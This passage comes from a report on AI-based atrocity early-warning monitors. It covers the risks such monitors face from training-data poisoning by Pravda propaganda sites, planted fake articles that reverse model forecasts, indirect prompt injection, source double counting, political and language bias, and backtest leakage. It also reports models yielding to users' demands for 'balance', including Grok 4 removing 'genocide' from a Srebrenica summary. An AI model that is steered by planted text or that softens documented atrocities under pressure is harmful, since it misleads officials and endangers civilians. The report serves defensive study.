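The tests used different questions and scoring rules, so the table doesn't show a trend. Some of the models were also weak. Demos included GPT-4.1 Mini, which OpenAI has since retired.

The 5 percent result is less reassuring for an atrocity monitor, which asks narrow questions about remote districts with few reputable reports. The chatbots were most likely to cite Pravda on such questions. The Demos result is also a particular concern because monitors rely heavily on human rights groups, and all five models cited the fake one favourably.

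Operators can block a propaganda site from a monitor's searches, but they can't remove its articles from a model already trained on them. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found about 40,000 English-language Pravda pages in Common Crawl, a web archive that many AI developers use for training, up from 37 a year earlier. The effect on models seems uneven. DFRLab got an older Meta model to reproduce a Russian state media article almost word for word, but could not get the same result with articles from another Russian operation that had nearly 10,000 pages in the archive.

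### One false article

A web page can contain instructions for the AI model that reads it, such as to ignore other sources. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. Operators can screen incoming text for such instructions and prevent the model that reads articles from issuing alarms. But a false article can still mislead the model without any hidden instructions.

Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, tested five models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, on questions about share prices, politics, sport and the economy. They gave each model one invented news article that contained no instructions and no forecast. When the article pointed against the model's original forecast, the model reversed that forecast 82 percent of the time on share-price questions and 74 percent on the others, including 88 percent on politics. A genuine article in the same position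 changed only about a fifth of decisions.

Systems that searched more widely were more likely to find the planted article. Zhang and Stadie rebuilt two leading forecasting systems, whose agents run many searches for each question. The rebuilt systems found the article in about 90 percent of runs.

None of the questions concerned mass killing. The effect also weakened with time, so a two-year forecast might move less. In one set, 72 percent of opposing forecasts were reversed at seven days and 54 percent at 30 days. But reversing a yes-or-no forecast meant moving it across 50 percent, whereas an article that raised a country's estimated risk from 2 to 6 percent would cross a 5 percent alarm threshold.

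The models could not reliably identify the fakes by reading them. When Zhang and Stadie asked whether individual passages were fabricated, the models flagged 98 percent of the false passages and 46 percent of the genuine ones. Real news from after a model's training can look as unfamiliar as invented news. The strongest combination of published defences that Zhang and Stadie tested discarded 39 percent of the genuine news and still failed against 16 altered copies of real articles. A monitor therefore needs evidence from outside the text to identify fakes reliably.

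### Killing behind a blackout

On 8 January 2026, as security forces escalated their crackdown on nationwide protests, Iran's government cut off the internet. The next day, Iran Human Rights reported that at least 51 protesters had been killed (*Internet Blackout Amid Growing Iran Protests*, 2026). Ten days later, it reported at least 3,428 killed and warned that the true number was probably much higher (*Documented Figures Far Below Reality of Protester Killings*, 2026). Estimates collected in Salari's *Iran protests death toll could surpass 30,000, reports claim* (2026) ranged from about 3,100 to more than 30,000. Human Rights Watch (2026) reported that the shutdown severely hampered efforts to corroborate the killings.

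The government's own total was 3,117 deaths. According to DW, officials described 2,427 of the dead as "innocent people and guardians of order and security" and blamed foreign enemies for terrorism during the protests. A monitor that accepted these categories could conclude that the state had killed at most the other 690, which is below the usual threshold of 1,000 for a mass killing.

Expelling journalists can have a similar effect over a longer period. Some of the missing evidence may appear later. In Access Now's *When repression meets resistance*, the activist Maria Sarungi describes how Tanzanians filmed shootings during a blackout in October 2025 and managed to send out small batches of video before the blackout ended.

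### Tracing a report to its origin

The first defence is to find out who originally made a claim and how they knew. DW did this for the Sudan videos by searching for earlier copies, reading a creator's watermark and listening to the dialogue. For text, a monitor can follow attributions such as "according to the army" back to the first account.

*Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) gives a usable test, which sorts an AI agent's sources by "evidence root" and requires at least two different roots. A reprint has the same root as the original, and two articles based on one press release share a root. The phrase "multiple outlets report" does not add a root. Two reporters who separately interviewed survivors of the same attack have different roots.

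Tracing takes time. DW published its findings on 5 November, a week after the video of the mother had begun to spread widely. Tracing also works badly for reports from small local outlets, which may have to hide a witness's identity to keep that person alive. A monitor that discards every claim it can't trace will lose some of the most valuable reports. It should mark those claims as untraced and keep looking for other evidence.

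### Twenty articles and one spokesman

Take a country with a 5 percent risk of an onset in the coming year. A rebel spokesman tells a news agency that soldiers have burned a village and killed its inhabitants, and 19 other outlets reprint the story. Assume that such claims have a likelihood ratio of 2. Counted once, the claim doubles the odds and raises the risk to 9.5 percent. If a monitor treats the articles as 20 independent reports, it doubles the odds 20 times:

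$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = 2^{20}\times\frac{0.05}{0.95}\approx 55{,}000$$

The estimated risk becomes 99.998 percent. Even with a likelihood ratio of only 1.2, it would reach 67 percent instead of 5.9.

The effect on false alarms is just as large. Among 1,000 country-years with a 5 percent risk, 50 would have an onset and 950 would be quiet. If such a claim appears before 40 percent of onsets and in 20 percent of quiet years, it appears before 20 onsets and in 190 quiet years. A monitor that counts reprints would put the probability of an onset close to 100 percent in all 210 cases, and 190 of those would be false alarms.

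Real sources often overlap only in part. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, cite a formula for sources whose errors follow a normal distribution with the same variance and a correlation of $\rho$. It gives the number of independent sources that $k$ overlapping ones are worth:

$$n = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

The table shows the result of applying it to the 20 articles. The result is only approximate, because a claim about a massacre is not a measurement with normally distributed errors.

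| Correlation between errors | Independent reports the 20 articles are worth | A 5% risk becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (pure reprints) | 1 | 9.5% |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 16% |
| 0.2 | 4.2 | 49% |
| 0 (fully independent) | 20 | 99.998% |

At a correlation of 0.5, even a million articles would be worth no more than two independent ones.

### Counting origins instead of articles

Reprints are common even when no one is trying to deceive. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, found that at least 18.9 percent of 200,000 English-language news articles were close copies of an article from another outlet. They also gave four models false claims about invented people. Microsoft's phi4 accepted 21 percent of the claims when it saw one report and 90 percent when it saw three identical reports from different outlets.

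Stronger models seem to handle exact copies better. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rise from 64 to 76 percent was not statistically significant, and *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that most models heavily discount exact repetition. But Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted every false claim when the three reports used different wording, and someone planting a story can easily have a model reword it.

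*Whose Facts Win?* (2026) reports that telling models to consider credibility and repetition reduced the influence of repetition but rarely removed it. When Metales and colleagues told Gemini 2.5 Pro that all the reports were reprints of one story, it rejected every claim, both true and false.

Telling a model to count each source once can also make its estimates worse. Shao and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol with this instruction on reports that shared a source but erred independently, as reports by different journalists at one agency might. Both models followed the instruction in all 744 cases, and their probabilities moved further from the correct ones.

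Removing the copies before the model reads them is safer. In a simulated news stream, showing the model only one report from each group of copies reduced the share of copied lies it accepted by 10 to 24 percentage points. The share of true claims it accepted fell by at most 4.2 points on average. But copies can be hard to find. Software that compared wording linked 92 percent of lightly edited reprints to their originals but none of the AI-written rewrites. Comparing names, numbers and other details caught 81 to 91 percent of the rewrites, but only 17 percent of the articles that journalists had based on a shared source, because journalists usually add their own details.

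Asking several AI agents to vote doesn't replace this step. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), agents that read the same feed accepted a rumour more than half the time, both when they voted and when another model judged the original material.

A stricter rule requires two independent sources before accepting any claim. Most of the true reports it rejects would come from local outlets, which are often the only ones to report an attack. In Metales and colleagues' simulation, such a rule rejected half of all true claims when half had only one source, and 78 percent when four-fifths did. It still accepted over 40 percent of the copied lies, because the software misclassified some copies as independent sources.

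Iran Human Rights follows a two-source rule, and in January it stopped publishing daily death tolls because the blackout made confirmation too slow. A monitor with the same rule would have had least to report when the killing was at its worst. The rule suits published death tolls better than early warnings, because one unconfirmed report can be enough reason for an analyst to investigate.

### Weighing sources by their record

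When a claim has only one source, that source's past accuracy can help a monitor judge it. Iran Human Rights calculates that over five years the Iranian authorities announced an average of 12 percent of the executions the group had verified. A monitor should therefore treat an official Iranian figure for state killings as a probable undercount.

The monitor shouldn't correct the official protest toll mechanically. Dividing it by 0.12 gives about 26,000 deaths, which is within the range of published estimates, but that match doesn't show that the correction is valid. Officials may hide executions and protest deaths to different degrees, and in January they chose to publish a total that supported their account.

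Operators also can't rely on the model to weigh sources by reliability. In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang (2026) gave small open models the same invented articles under different publishers' names. The articles shifted forecasts by about 21 percentage points whether the label was a major news agency or an obscure site. Limiting the system to the 2,000 most frequent publishers in the archive blocked articles from unknown sites, but falsely labelling the articles with approved names restored the full effect. A monitor therefore has to verify where an article came from, for example by fetching it from the publisher's own site.

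The approved list left out four-fifths of the archive's roughly 10,600 publishers. This didn't reduce accuracy on Lu and Zhang's questions, which came from popular forecasting sites, but it could do far more harm in Darfur, where the first report of an attack may come from a small radio station. Operators could instead score local outlets on more common events, such as clashes that ACLED later confirms, and give new outlets a modest weight until they have a record. Building that record would take months, and a source that has been accurate for years can still lie about an atrocity.

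### Satellite images and displacement

Physical evidence is harder to plant than an article. EBU Spotlight's *Sudan's 'forgotten war' sparks fake viral content* describes how Yale researchers used satellite images of El Fasher to identify what appeared to be bodies and bloodstains. Images could also have warned of the attack, because they showed RSF troops building a raised sand barrier around the city. The barrier was complete by early October, weeks before the RSF took El Fasher.

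Untrained readers can easily misinterpret satellite images. After the Yale findings, social media users searched Google Maps and thought they had found more massacres. Journalists at the Belgian broadcaster VRT found that the pictures dated from March 2024 and that the stains in them were already visible before the war. The site may have been a cattle slaughterhouse.

Displacement can also support a report. People who had fled El Fasher were arriving in the town of Tawila by 28 October, two days after the takeover. But their arrival confirmed the attack only after it had happened, and arrivals alone don't show who killed whom.

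To check a report by satellite, operators must wait for a clear image and for someone qualified to interpret it. Killings inside buildings, or of a few people in each of many villages, may leave nothing visible from space. Operators can be more confident in a local report when an image supports it, but they would reject many true reports if they always required an image.

### Silence as a signal

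Some people in danger already treat a loss of communications as a warning. An aid worker in Myanmar told Access Now that people run for shelter when their phones lose signal, because air strikes often follow. Iran's blackout also had precedents. Amnesty International's *Iran* (2026) reports that security forces killed hundreds of people during a near-total shutdown in 2019 and hundreds more in 2022, when the authorities again cut access. On 9 January, Iran Human Rights cited the 2019 crackdown when it warned of more deaths.

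Internet shutdowns are too common to justify an alarm each time. Access Now counted 313 in 52 countries in 2025. Only 70 coincided with grave abuses, a category that includes torture and individual murders. About two mass killings begin each year, so an alarm at every shutdown would produce more than 150 alarms for each mass killing, even if a shutdown preceded every one. Myanmar and India would account for half of the alarms.

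Counting countries instead of shutdowns helps somewhat. About three in ten countries had a shutdown in 2025. If every country with an onset also had a shutdown that year, the likelihood ratio would be a little over 3, which would raise a 5 percent risk to about 15 percent. That is an upper limit, and some of those shutdowns would begin after the killing did. The signal should be stronger when a country that has killed protesters under cover of a blackout before imposes a nationwide one during mass protests, but there are too few cases to measure how much stronger.

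Treating an internet blackout as a warning sign has two advantages over the other defences: it requires no local report, and monitors can detect a blackout within hours. But it adds false alarms, because power cuts and damaged cables also interrupt the internet. Russia's government also imposed hundreds or thousands of disruptions in 2025, which it mostly justified as protection against drones. Even detection within hours may be too late, since in Iran the killing escalated on the same day as the blackout.

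Even when a blackout doesn't justify an alarm, a monitor should account for it when reports drop. If recorded attacks fall from 40 a week to 5 because witnesses can't get online, a monitor that treats the fall as a decline in violence will lower its risk estimate for the country while attacks are going unreported. The monitor should keep its last estimate until communications return, and then recount the attacks from the blackout.

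## Checking a monitor for political bias

A monitor that is biased against some armed groups can mislead officials even when nobody has tampered with its sources. Suppose an army and a rebel group each attack civilians 100 times in a year. The monitor records 90 percent of the rebels' attacks but only 60 percent of the army's, perhaps because news reports repeat the army's description of its raids as security operations. If an alarm requires 80 recorded attacks, the monitor will raise one about the rebels, with 90, but not about the army, with 60.

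Lowering the threshold to 60 would produce the missed warning about the army, but it would also cause false alarms about the rebels, who would then set off an alarm after only 67 attacks. The monitor's overall recall of 75 percent would not show this problem.

A new report about an army deserves more concern if that army has massacred villagers before, so treating two groups differently isn't always bias. But that history should affect the probability estimate, and the statistical ranking already includes past mass killings. When a monitor codes a report, it should give the same act the same label whoever committed it, so that the army's record isn't counted twice.

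### Battles recorded as attacks on civilians

Muki and Owolabi looked for this kind of bias in six models, using 1,000 ACLED events each from Nigeria and Cameroon. The events dated from 2020 to 2024, and half involved state forces. Four of the models were general ones with 3 to 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), far smaller than leading models. The researchers trained the other two, AfroConfliBERT and AfroConfliLLAMA, on 81,104 ACLED records from Africa.

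The table shows how often each model confused battles with attacks on civilians.

| Model | Battles labelled as attacks, Cameroon (of 339) | Battles labelled as attacks, Nigeria (of 409) | Attacks labelled as battles, Cameroon (of 362) | Attacks labelled as battles, Nigeria (of 273) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 62 (18.3%) | 46 (11.2%) | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 35 (10.3%) | 25 (6.1%) | 0 | 0 |
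| Mistral 7B | 16 (4.7%) | 3 (0.7%) | 6 | 3 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 14 (4.1%) | 5 (1.2%) | 6 | 2 |
| AfroConfliBERT | 2 (0.6%) | 4 (1.0%) | 1 | 0 |
| AfroConfliLLAMA | 1 (0.3%) | 1 (0.2%) | 3 | 1 |

Gemma never mistook an attack on civilians for a battle, but it did mistake battles for attacks on civilians. Because most wars have many battles, this error can cause false alarms. Suppose a war has 900 battles and 100 attacks on civilians. At its error rate in Cameroon, Gemma would record about 165 of the battles as attacks on civilians. If the number of battles then doubled and the number of real attacks stayed the same, recorded attacks would rise 62 percent, from 265 to 429, which could set off a false alarm.

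Gemma's errors did not differ reliably between state forces and other groups. It exaggerated attacks by everyone.

### State forces and other armed groups

In Nigeria, all six models labelled events involving state forces as attacks on civilians 18 to 36 percentage points less often than events involving other groups. This gap does not account for what the state forces did, so it does not by itself show the bias in favour of the state that Muki and Owolabi report. AfroConfliBERT had a gap of 31 points, yet its labels differed from ACLED's on only 28 of the 1,000 events. Even if all 28 differences favoured the state, they would explain fewer than 6 of the 31 points, and the rest comes from ACLED's own labels.

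Comparing error rates is fairer because it takes the correct label into account. In Nigeria, Mistral recognised attacks on civilians by state forces 22.5 points less often than attacks by other groups. Llama falsely flagged Nigeria's non-state groups 17.7 points more often than the state. The specially trained models were far more accurate overall, but their error rates also differed between the two sides. AfroConfliLLAMA missed state attacks in Nigeria 6.6 points more often than attacks by other groups, while AfroConfliBERT falsely flagged the state in Cameroon 8.4 points more often than non-state groups. An operator who assumed that every model favours governments, and corrected for it, would make AfroConfliBERT's errors in Cameroon worse.

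Muki and Owolabi also changed the wording of clear-cut events. In Cameroon, adding the phrase "violating human rights" changed four of six labels (66.7 percent). Because the researchers pooled results from six models, all six labels may concern a single event. The true rate could be anywhere from 22 to 96 percent.

The Nigerian results are firmer. Adding "unprovoked" changed 21 percent of 114 labels, while harmless edits, such as replacing Monday with Tuesday, changed 4 percent. Some of the label changes after adding "unprovoked" may be reasonable, because an unprovoked shooting is more likely to be an attack on civilians. But the word often comes from one side's spokesman, who could use it to influence the monitor.

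Changing the name of an armed group had no measurable effect beyond that of harmless edits. However, the replacements that Muki and Owolabi list for Nigeria are all names for state forces, such as "security forces" and "government troops", so these replacements don't show whether a model would judge the same act differently if rebels had committed it.

A model's explanation of its answer cannot replace such a test. When added words changed Llama's label, the explanation almost always changed too, but it mentioned the added words only 18 percent of the time.

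No one seems to have published an equivalent test of frontier models, which may make far fewer of these mistakes. But in tests on other tasks, even recent models' answers about wars varied with the language of the question and the countries involved.

### The language of the question

Steinert and Kazenwadel (2025), in *How user language affects conflict fatality estimates in ChatGPT*, asked GPT-3.5 how many people had died in each of 50 Israeli and 50 Turkish airstrikes. They repeated every question 50 times in the attacker's language and 50 times in the language of the group under attack. On average, the estimates were 34 percent lower in Hebrew than in Arabic and 33 percent lower in Turkish than in Kurdish. GPT-3.5 also denied that a strike had happened, or described a different event, 50 times in Hebrew but seven times in Arabic. A smaller test of GPT-4, with ten airstrikes from each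 conflict, showed the same trends.

A gap of that size could turn an estimate of 1,000 deaths into 660 and keep a mass killing from being recorded. But the higher estimate wasn't necessarily closer to the truth. When Arabic news outlets had reported a death toll, their figures agreed with the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), but GPT-3.5's Arabic estimates were much higher. The model seems to have used numbers from better-known attacks. When asked in Turkish about Turkish airstrikes, it often described 13 Turkish captives whom Kurdish militants had killed in a cave.

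GPT-3.5 was answering from memory. A monitor that reads an article reporting 30 deaths can take the number from the text, so it should be less vulnerable to political bias. The risk returns if the article gives no number and the monitor supplies one.

Newer models still give different opinions in different languages. Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash to rate 20 statements about the war in Ukraine in 112 languages. On a scale from −100 (fully pro-Ukrainian) to 100 (fully pro-Russian), the average was −70 in Ukrainian and −45 in Russian. The answers leaned towards Ukraine in every language, but least in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic.

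Countries whose languages produced more Russia-leaning answers also tended to have a more favourable public view of Russia. Chupilkin suggests that propaganda in the training data may be responsible. Alternatively, models may understand languages such as Sango less well and give answers closer to the middle. The test covered only opinions, so it does not show that these models would miscount deaths in a report.

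Rating urgency is closer to a monitor's work. *LLM-Powered Automatic Translation and Urgency in Crisis Scenarios* (2026) found that Llama 3.2 rated the same gas leak as more urgent in some languages than in others, while people rating translated scenarios were mostly consistent. If a monitor sorts alerts by such ratings, it could rank a Bengali report below an English report of the same attack.

### The country where the developer is based

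A model might favour its developer's country. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, tested seven small models before and after post-training, the stage in which developers shape how a model answers. They described incidents to the models, such as one country shooting down another's military aircraft, and asked which country had acted more justifiably.

Post-training moved all three Western models away from China and three of the four Chinese models towards it. Six of the seven models therefore shifted in line with where they were made, but if the direction of each shift were random, a split at least that lopsided would occur about one time in eight. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 went from neutral to favouring China by odds of about 18 to 1, and was the only Chinese model that clearly favoured China afterwards.

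Other tests suggest that the developer's country is a poor guide to a model's political bias. In *PowerBench*, Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026) gave 12 American and 12 Chinese models requests for help with gaining power or taking it from someone else. Both groups were more likely to help others take power from Americans than the reverse. The differences were small, and deciding whether to refuse a request is a different task from classifying an attack.

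*Friend or Foe?* (2026) compared four models adapted from the same original for different language communities. It tested them on disputed claims such as Russia's denial of atrocities at Bucha and Mariupol. The training text, its languages and the question format affected the models' answers more than the community each model was meant for.

In *Poli-Bias*, Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) wrote 61 scenarios involving genocide, war crimes and other violations. They gave each scenario to seven open models twice, with the aggressor and the victim swapped. The models classified the act under international law, rated its severity or defended one side. A judge model then scored each pair of answers from 0 to 15 for how unevenly it treated the two countries.

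Every model was less even-handed about countries in conflict or political tension than about invented countries and real ones with no recent conflict. The difference ranged from 0.5 to 2.1 points. Average scores were worst for China and Taiwan and for Russia and Ukraine.

In 22 percent of the pairs involving countries in conflict or tension, Qwen3.5-122B rejected the scenario, for instance as factually wrong, when one country was the aggressor but accepted it when the other was. The larger Qwen model did this in 14 percent of pairs, and the five models from other developers did it in at most 2.8 percent. This failure would be especially serious in a monitor, because the monitor would discard reports of one government's crimes while raising alarms about its rival's.

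Bias can also enter when an analyst asks for a summary. In *Can AI Make Conflicts Worse?*, Kryshtal (2026) ran 90 conversations with each of nine model configurations. Depending on the configuration, between 6 and 47 percent of conversations ended in a serious failure, such as presenting genocide denial as a valid opinion. When users pressed for "balance" about documented atrocities, five of the nine configurations failed at least 80 percent of the time. Grok 4 agreed to remove the word "genocide" from the title of a summary about Srebrenica, although international courts have ruled that the killings there were genocide.

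Claude Sonnet 4 with extended reasoning failed in only 7 percent of conversations where users pressed for balance. The same model also judged the conversations, so that result needs some caution. The other results still suggest that telling a monitor to be balanced could make its summaries less accurate.

### Bias in the yardstick

Evaluators can measure a monitor's errors only against a record of what happened, and that record may itself be biased. A model trained on ACLED's labels will look neutral when evaluators score it against ACLED, even if both miss the same killings. They are most likely to miss the same killings in countries with little news coverage.

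ACLED's coders also have to make debatable choices. To distinguish a battle from an attack on civilians, they must decide whether an armed group was organised and whether the attackers meant to hit civilians. The available reports often leave both unclear. ACLED's reviews can make these choices more consistent, but they can't add attacks that nobody reported.

Some choices determine which country a death is recorded under. According to *Naming places makes AI models fabricate disaster damage* (2026), UCDP records deaths in Gaza and the West Bank under Israel. The Early Warning Project doesn't count civilian deaths in the war between Israel and Hamas. If a developer trained a monitor on one record and tested it on the other, its handling of these deaths would look like an error even though it had followed its instructions.

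UCDP deals with some of this uncertainty by publishing low, best and high figures. *The underreported death toll of wars* explains that when an estimate comes from a "biased but still credible source", UCDP enters zero as the low figure and a conservative number as the best one. An evaluator can score a monitor against all three to see whether its apparent bias depends on which figure is used.

Expert-coded indicators raise a different concern because they record judgements instead of events. The Early Warning Project takes several of its measures of political freedom from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project that asks experts to rate countries. In 2024 the political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng argued that growing pessimism among such experts might explain much of the apparent worldwide decline in democracy. More factual measures, such as how often ruling parties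 lose elections, showed little change.

V-Dem's researchers disputed this explanation and argued that the factual measures miss important parts of democracy. V-Dem usually has several experts answer each question and uses a statistical model to adjust for those who rate more strictly. It also asks experts to rate descriptions of invented countries, much as Abboud and colleagues did with language models.

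### Why a government might contest a warning

These technical disputes become political when a country appears in a ranking. The Wire noted that India ranked fourth overall and first among countries not already experiencing large-scale violence. Many readers would take that as an accusation, even though the estimated risk was only 7.5 percent.

The Wire's article included no response from the Indian government. But a 2022 working paper from the prime minister's Economic Advisory Council had already criticized V-Dem and two other indices for relying on the opinions of a few unnamed experts. The same objection applies to any warning that uses V-Dem's ratings.

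India could also object to the threshold. A thousand deaths is fewer than one in a million Indians, but about one in 15,000 people in Guinea, which ranked tenth. Including population improves the forecast, but it also raises India's rank for a reason unrelated to how its government behaves.

A third possible complaint is that the list is selective. It covers killing within a country's borders, so it can rank India fourth while leaving out what other governments' armies do abroad. No test of a model's neutrality would detect this, because it results from how the list defines the killings it covers.

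The Early Warning Project can answer some of these complaints. It applies the same formula to every country, and anyone who thinks the ratings for India are unfair can change them in the online tool. The project also calls the assessment "a starting point for discussion".

A language model has no comparable formula. If a monitor flagged India after reading a month of news, its operator would need evidence that it would have flagged another country given the same reports. An operator without that evidence might quietly raise the threshold for powerful countries to avoid complaints, and the monitor would then miss warnings there.

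### Testing for bias

The operator can begin by swapping the actors in several hundred real reports, so that the army's actions are attributed to the rebels and vice versa. Either side must have been capable of the actions described, which excludes most bombing raids because few rebel groups have bombers. Each report also needs a version reworded without changing its meaning and a version with invented groups, because models sometimes change their answers for reasons unrelated to politics.

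These controls make a large difference. In Abboud and colleagues' study, swapping countries in conflict or tension raised the unevenness score by 1.24 points more than rewording the opening sentence did. Swapping invented or uncontested countries raised it by 0.57 points, so only about half of the first effect was due to the relationship between the countries.

The direction of the changes matters as much as their number. Suppose swapping the actors in 500 reports changes 60 labels. If 30 changes go against each side, the monitor is unstable but not biased. If 42 go against the rebels and 18 against the army, the monitor is probably biased, because a split that uneven would occur by chance only about three times in 1,000.

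The operator should next translate the same reports into every language the monitor reads, keeping the actors, death toll and label the same. Native speakers should check the translations, because a slur such as "kalar", which people in Myanmar use against the Rohingya, can lose its force in another language. The operator should vary the language of the instructions separately, as Nemkova and colleagues did.

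Swaps and translations show whether names and languages affect the monitor, but not how often it is wrong about real events. Measuring that requires events coded by people, from more than one record if possible. The operator should calculate missed attacks and false accusations separately for each actor and region. All six of Muki and Owolabi's models were less accurate in Cameroon than in neighbouring Nigeria, so even an average for West Africa could hide low accuracy in one country.

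Small differences in how often a monitor misses each side's attacks are hard to detect. If a monitor misses 5 percent of the rebels' attacks and 10 percent of the army's, the operator would need about 430 attacks by each side to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Muki and Owolabi's Nigerian sample had 273 attacks by all groups combined, so a test on it could easily have missed a gap that size.

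The operator should also run these tests on models from developers in different countries. When the models disagree about a report, a person can examine it. Agreement doesn't rule out bias, since American and Chinese models leaned the same way in Martorell and colleagues' study.

If the tests reveal a bias, an instruction to be neutral probably won't remove it. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues, 2025) found that such simple instructions had a limited effect on how models judged disputed historical events. In Muki and Owolabi's study, training on local data nearly eliminated the confusion between battles and attacks, but some differences between actors remained. Until the operator can correct the bias, people should review more of the reports about the group whose attacks the monitor tends to miss.

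Finally, the operator should publish the error rates for each actor, region and language, so that a government on the list can check them. But publishing every test report would show propagandists, who can already plant reports, which words change a label. The operator could therefore keep some test reports private and let outside auditors use them to test the monitor.

The published results apply only to the model and instructions that the operator tested. OLMo labelled 3 percent of Cameroon's battles as attacks on civilians when Muki and Owolabi gave it three examples of each category, and 11 percent when they gave it five.

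## Testing a monitor before anyone relies on it

The quickest way to test a monitor is to run it on past data, which researchers call backtesting. For example, an evaluator could give it the news up to March 1994, ask where a mass killing was about to begin, and check whether it named Rwanda. This works for a regression fitted only to data from earlier years, but a language model trained on many accounts of the Rwandan genocide can name Rwanda without forecasting anything.

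### Remembering instead of forecasting

Telling a model to ignore what it knows does not solve the problem. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) told nine models to use only knowledge from before January 2023 on 477 questions with known answers. The models did better on questions resolved before their training ended than on later ones, and the instruction closed only 48 percent of that gap overall and a third of it on politics and geopolitics. The models trained to reason at length had the largest remaining gaps, although nearly 99 percent of their written reasoning contained no reference to later events. An evaluator therefore can't rule out leakage by reading a model's reasoning.

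Models may score better on questions resolved before their training ended partly because of legitimate background knowledge. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, scored five leading models only on questions resolved after their training, so the models could not have memorised the answers. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier of these questions, because models know more about the period just before their training ended. Comparing scores before and after the end of training therefore can't separate memorised answers from fresher background knowledge.

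To measure memory alone, Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of the same model on the same documents, but removed the outcomes from one copy's set. A single document that gave the outcome improved the other copy's Brier score by about 0.01, and 64 documents improved it by 0.063. They describe the effect as a pull towards the truth:

$$p' = (1-w)\,p + w\,y$$

Here $p$ is the honest forecast, $y$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not, and $w$ is the strength of the pull toward $y$. On the questions where the honest forecast was furthest from the truth, $w$ fell to about 0.16. For a country that had an onset, a pull of that size would still raise an honest forecast of 2 percent to 18 percent, far above a 5 percent alarm threshold. It would also lower a 5.9 percent forecast for a country without an onset to just under 5 percent. A weak memory of the outcomes could therefore add hits and remove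 false alarms in the same test.

Zhang and Stadie tested leading models on forecasting questions and found a clear sign of leakage only in GPT-5.5. The other results were not significant, though the tests could have missed smaller effects. The GPT-5.5 estimate compared 60 questions from the three months before the end of its training with 339 from the three months after. Mass killings begin only about twice a year, which is too rarely for the same comparison. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) had a similar problem with forecasts of economic growth, because there were too few quarters to show whether models remembered individual results.

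### Later pages in old searches

A model with no memory of an event can still find the outcome online. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) searched for evidence on about 390 old forecasting questions and set the search engines to return only pages from before each question opened. At least one page contained major later information for 71 percent of the questions on Google and 81 percent on DuckDuckGo. At least one page revealed the answer for 41 percent on Google and 55 percent on DuckDuckGo.

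Some of these pages had an old publication date but newer contents, such as a 2017 missile database that its owners had kept updating. Others had recent headlines in a sidebar. A page could also reveal an answer by omission, as when a timeline of US–Iranian conflict up to 2025 mentioned no war. The Early Warning Project's list of past mass killings would reveal answers to a monitor in the same way, because a country's absence from the current list indicates that no episode began there.

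El Lahib and colleagues then had a model forecast 93 questions for which the search had returned the answer. Its Brier score was 0.244 with no pages, 0.242 with clean pages and 0.108 with the pages that leaked most, so nearly all the apparent benefit of searching came from the leaks.

Even with a perfect date filter, the ranking of search results can reflect later events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018. The results prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became internationally famous only during the pandemic. A search for old news about Darfur might likewise favour places that later became known for massacres.

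Evaluators can leak answers through the cases they choose. In a test that covers only Rwanda, Bosnia, Darfur and a few quiet countries, a country's inclusion is a clue that atrocities may have occurred there. A fair test covers every country in every year.

### Cut-offs, archives and hidden names

The cleanest remedy is to test a model only on events that happened after its training. Developers' stated cut-off dates are unreliable, so Paleka and colleagues recommend using the release date as a strict limit, provided that later system prompts don't add newer facts. But a model released six months ago can be tested on only about one onset. An older model could be tested on more, but the results would provide little evidence about the model an operator plans to use.

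Filters can remove most of the later pages. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes four layers of protection: a date limit on searches, a second model that looks for leaks, date limits on other tools, and a block on sites that publish the answers. In *OracleProto*, Ma, Ruan and colleagues (2026) combined training cut-offs with filtered searches and found leaks in 1.37 percent of the remaining results. But their models could see up to 20 results per question. If the leaks were spread at random, about a quarter of questions with 20 results would include at least one.

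El Lahib and colleagues recommend archived copies of web pages because these can't change after the event. Archives cover less than the live web, however, and are likely to lack material such as local radio reports from Darfur. They also don't remove what the model learned about the event in training.

Hiding names is meant to block that memory. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Anonymization and Information Loss*, found that models predicted credit downgrades much less accurately from anonymised texts because useful information had been lost. *Named Entity Swapping for Metadata Anonymization in a Text Corpus* (2025) replaces names with other names instead of deleting them, but this also distorts the meaning. Such losses would do serious harm to an atrocity monitor's forecasts, which depend on who commands the troops and what they did last time. Even with names hidden, a model might recognise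 Rwanda from a president's plane being shot down in April.

Newer methods try to change or check how a model uses its memory. *TEMPO* (2026) trains a model to use only evidence from before a cut-off date in its reasoning. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) splits a model's explanation into claims and checks the date of each. Both methods target the model's reasoning, but Li and colleagues found that memory can improve a forecast even when the reasoning shows no sign of it.

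Backtests are useful for rejecting monitors. A monitor that misses Darfur, even though its training data may include what happened there, is unlikely to catch the next case. But a good score on past cases can't show that a monitor will improve on the yearly ranking.

### A test that runs forward

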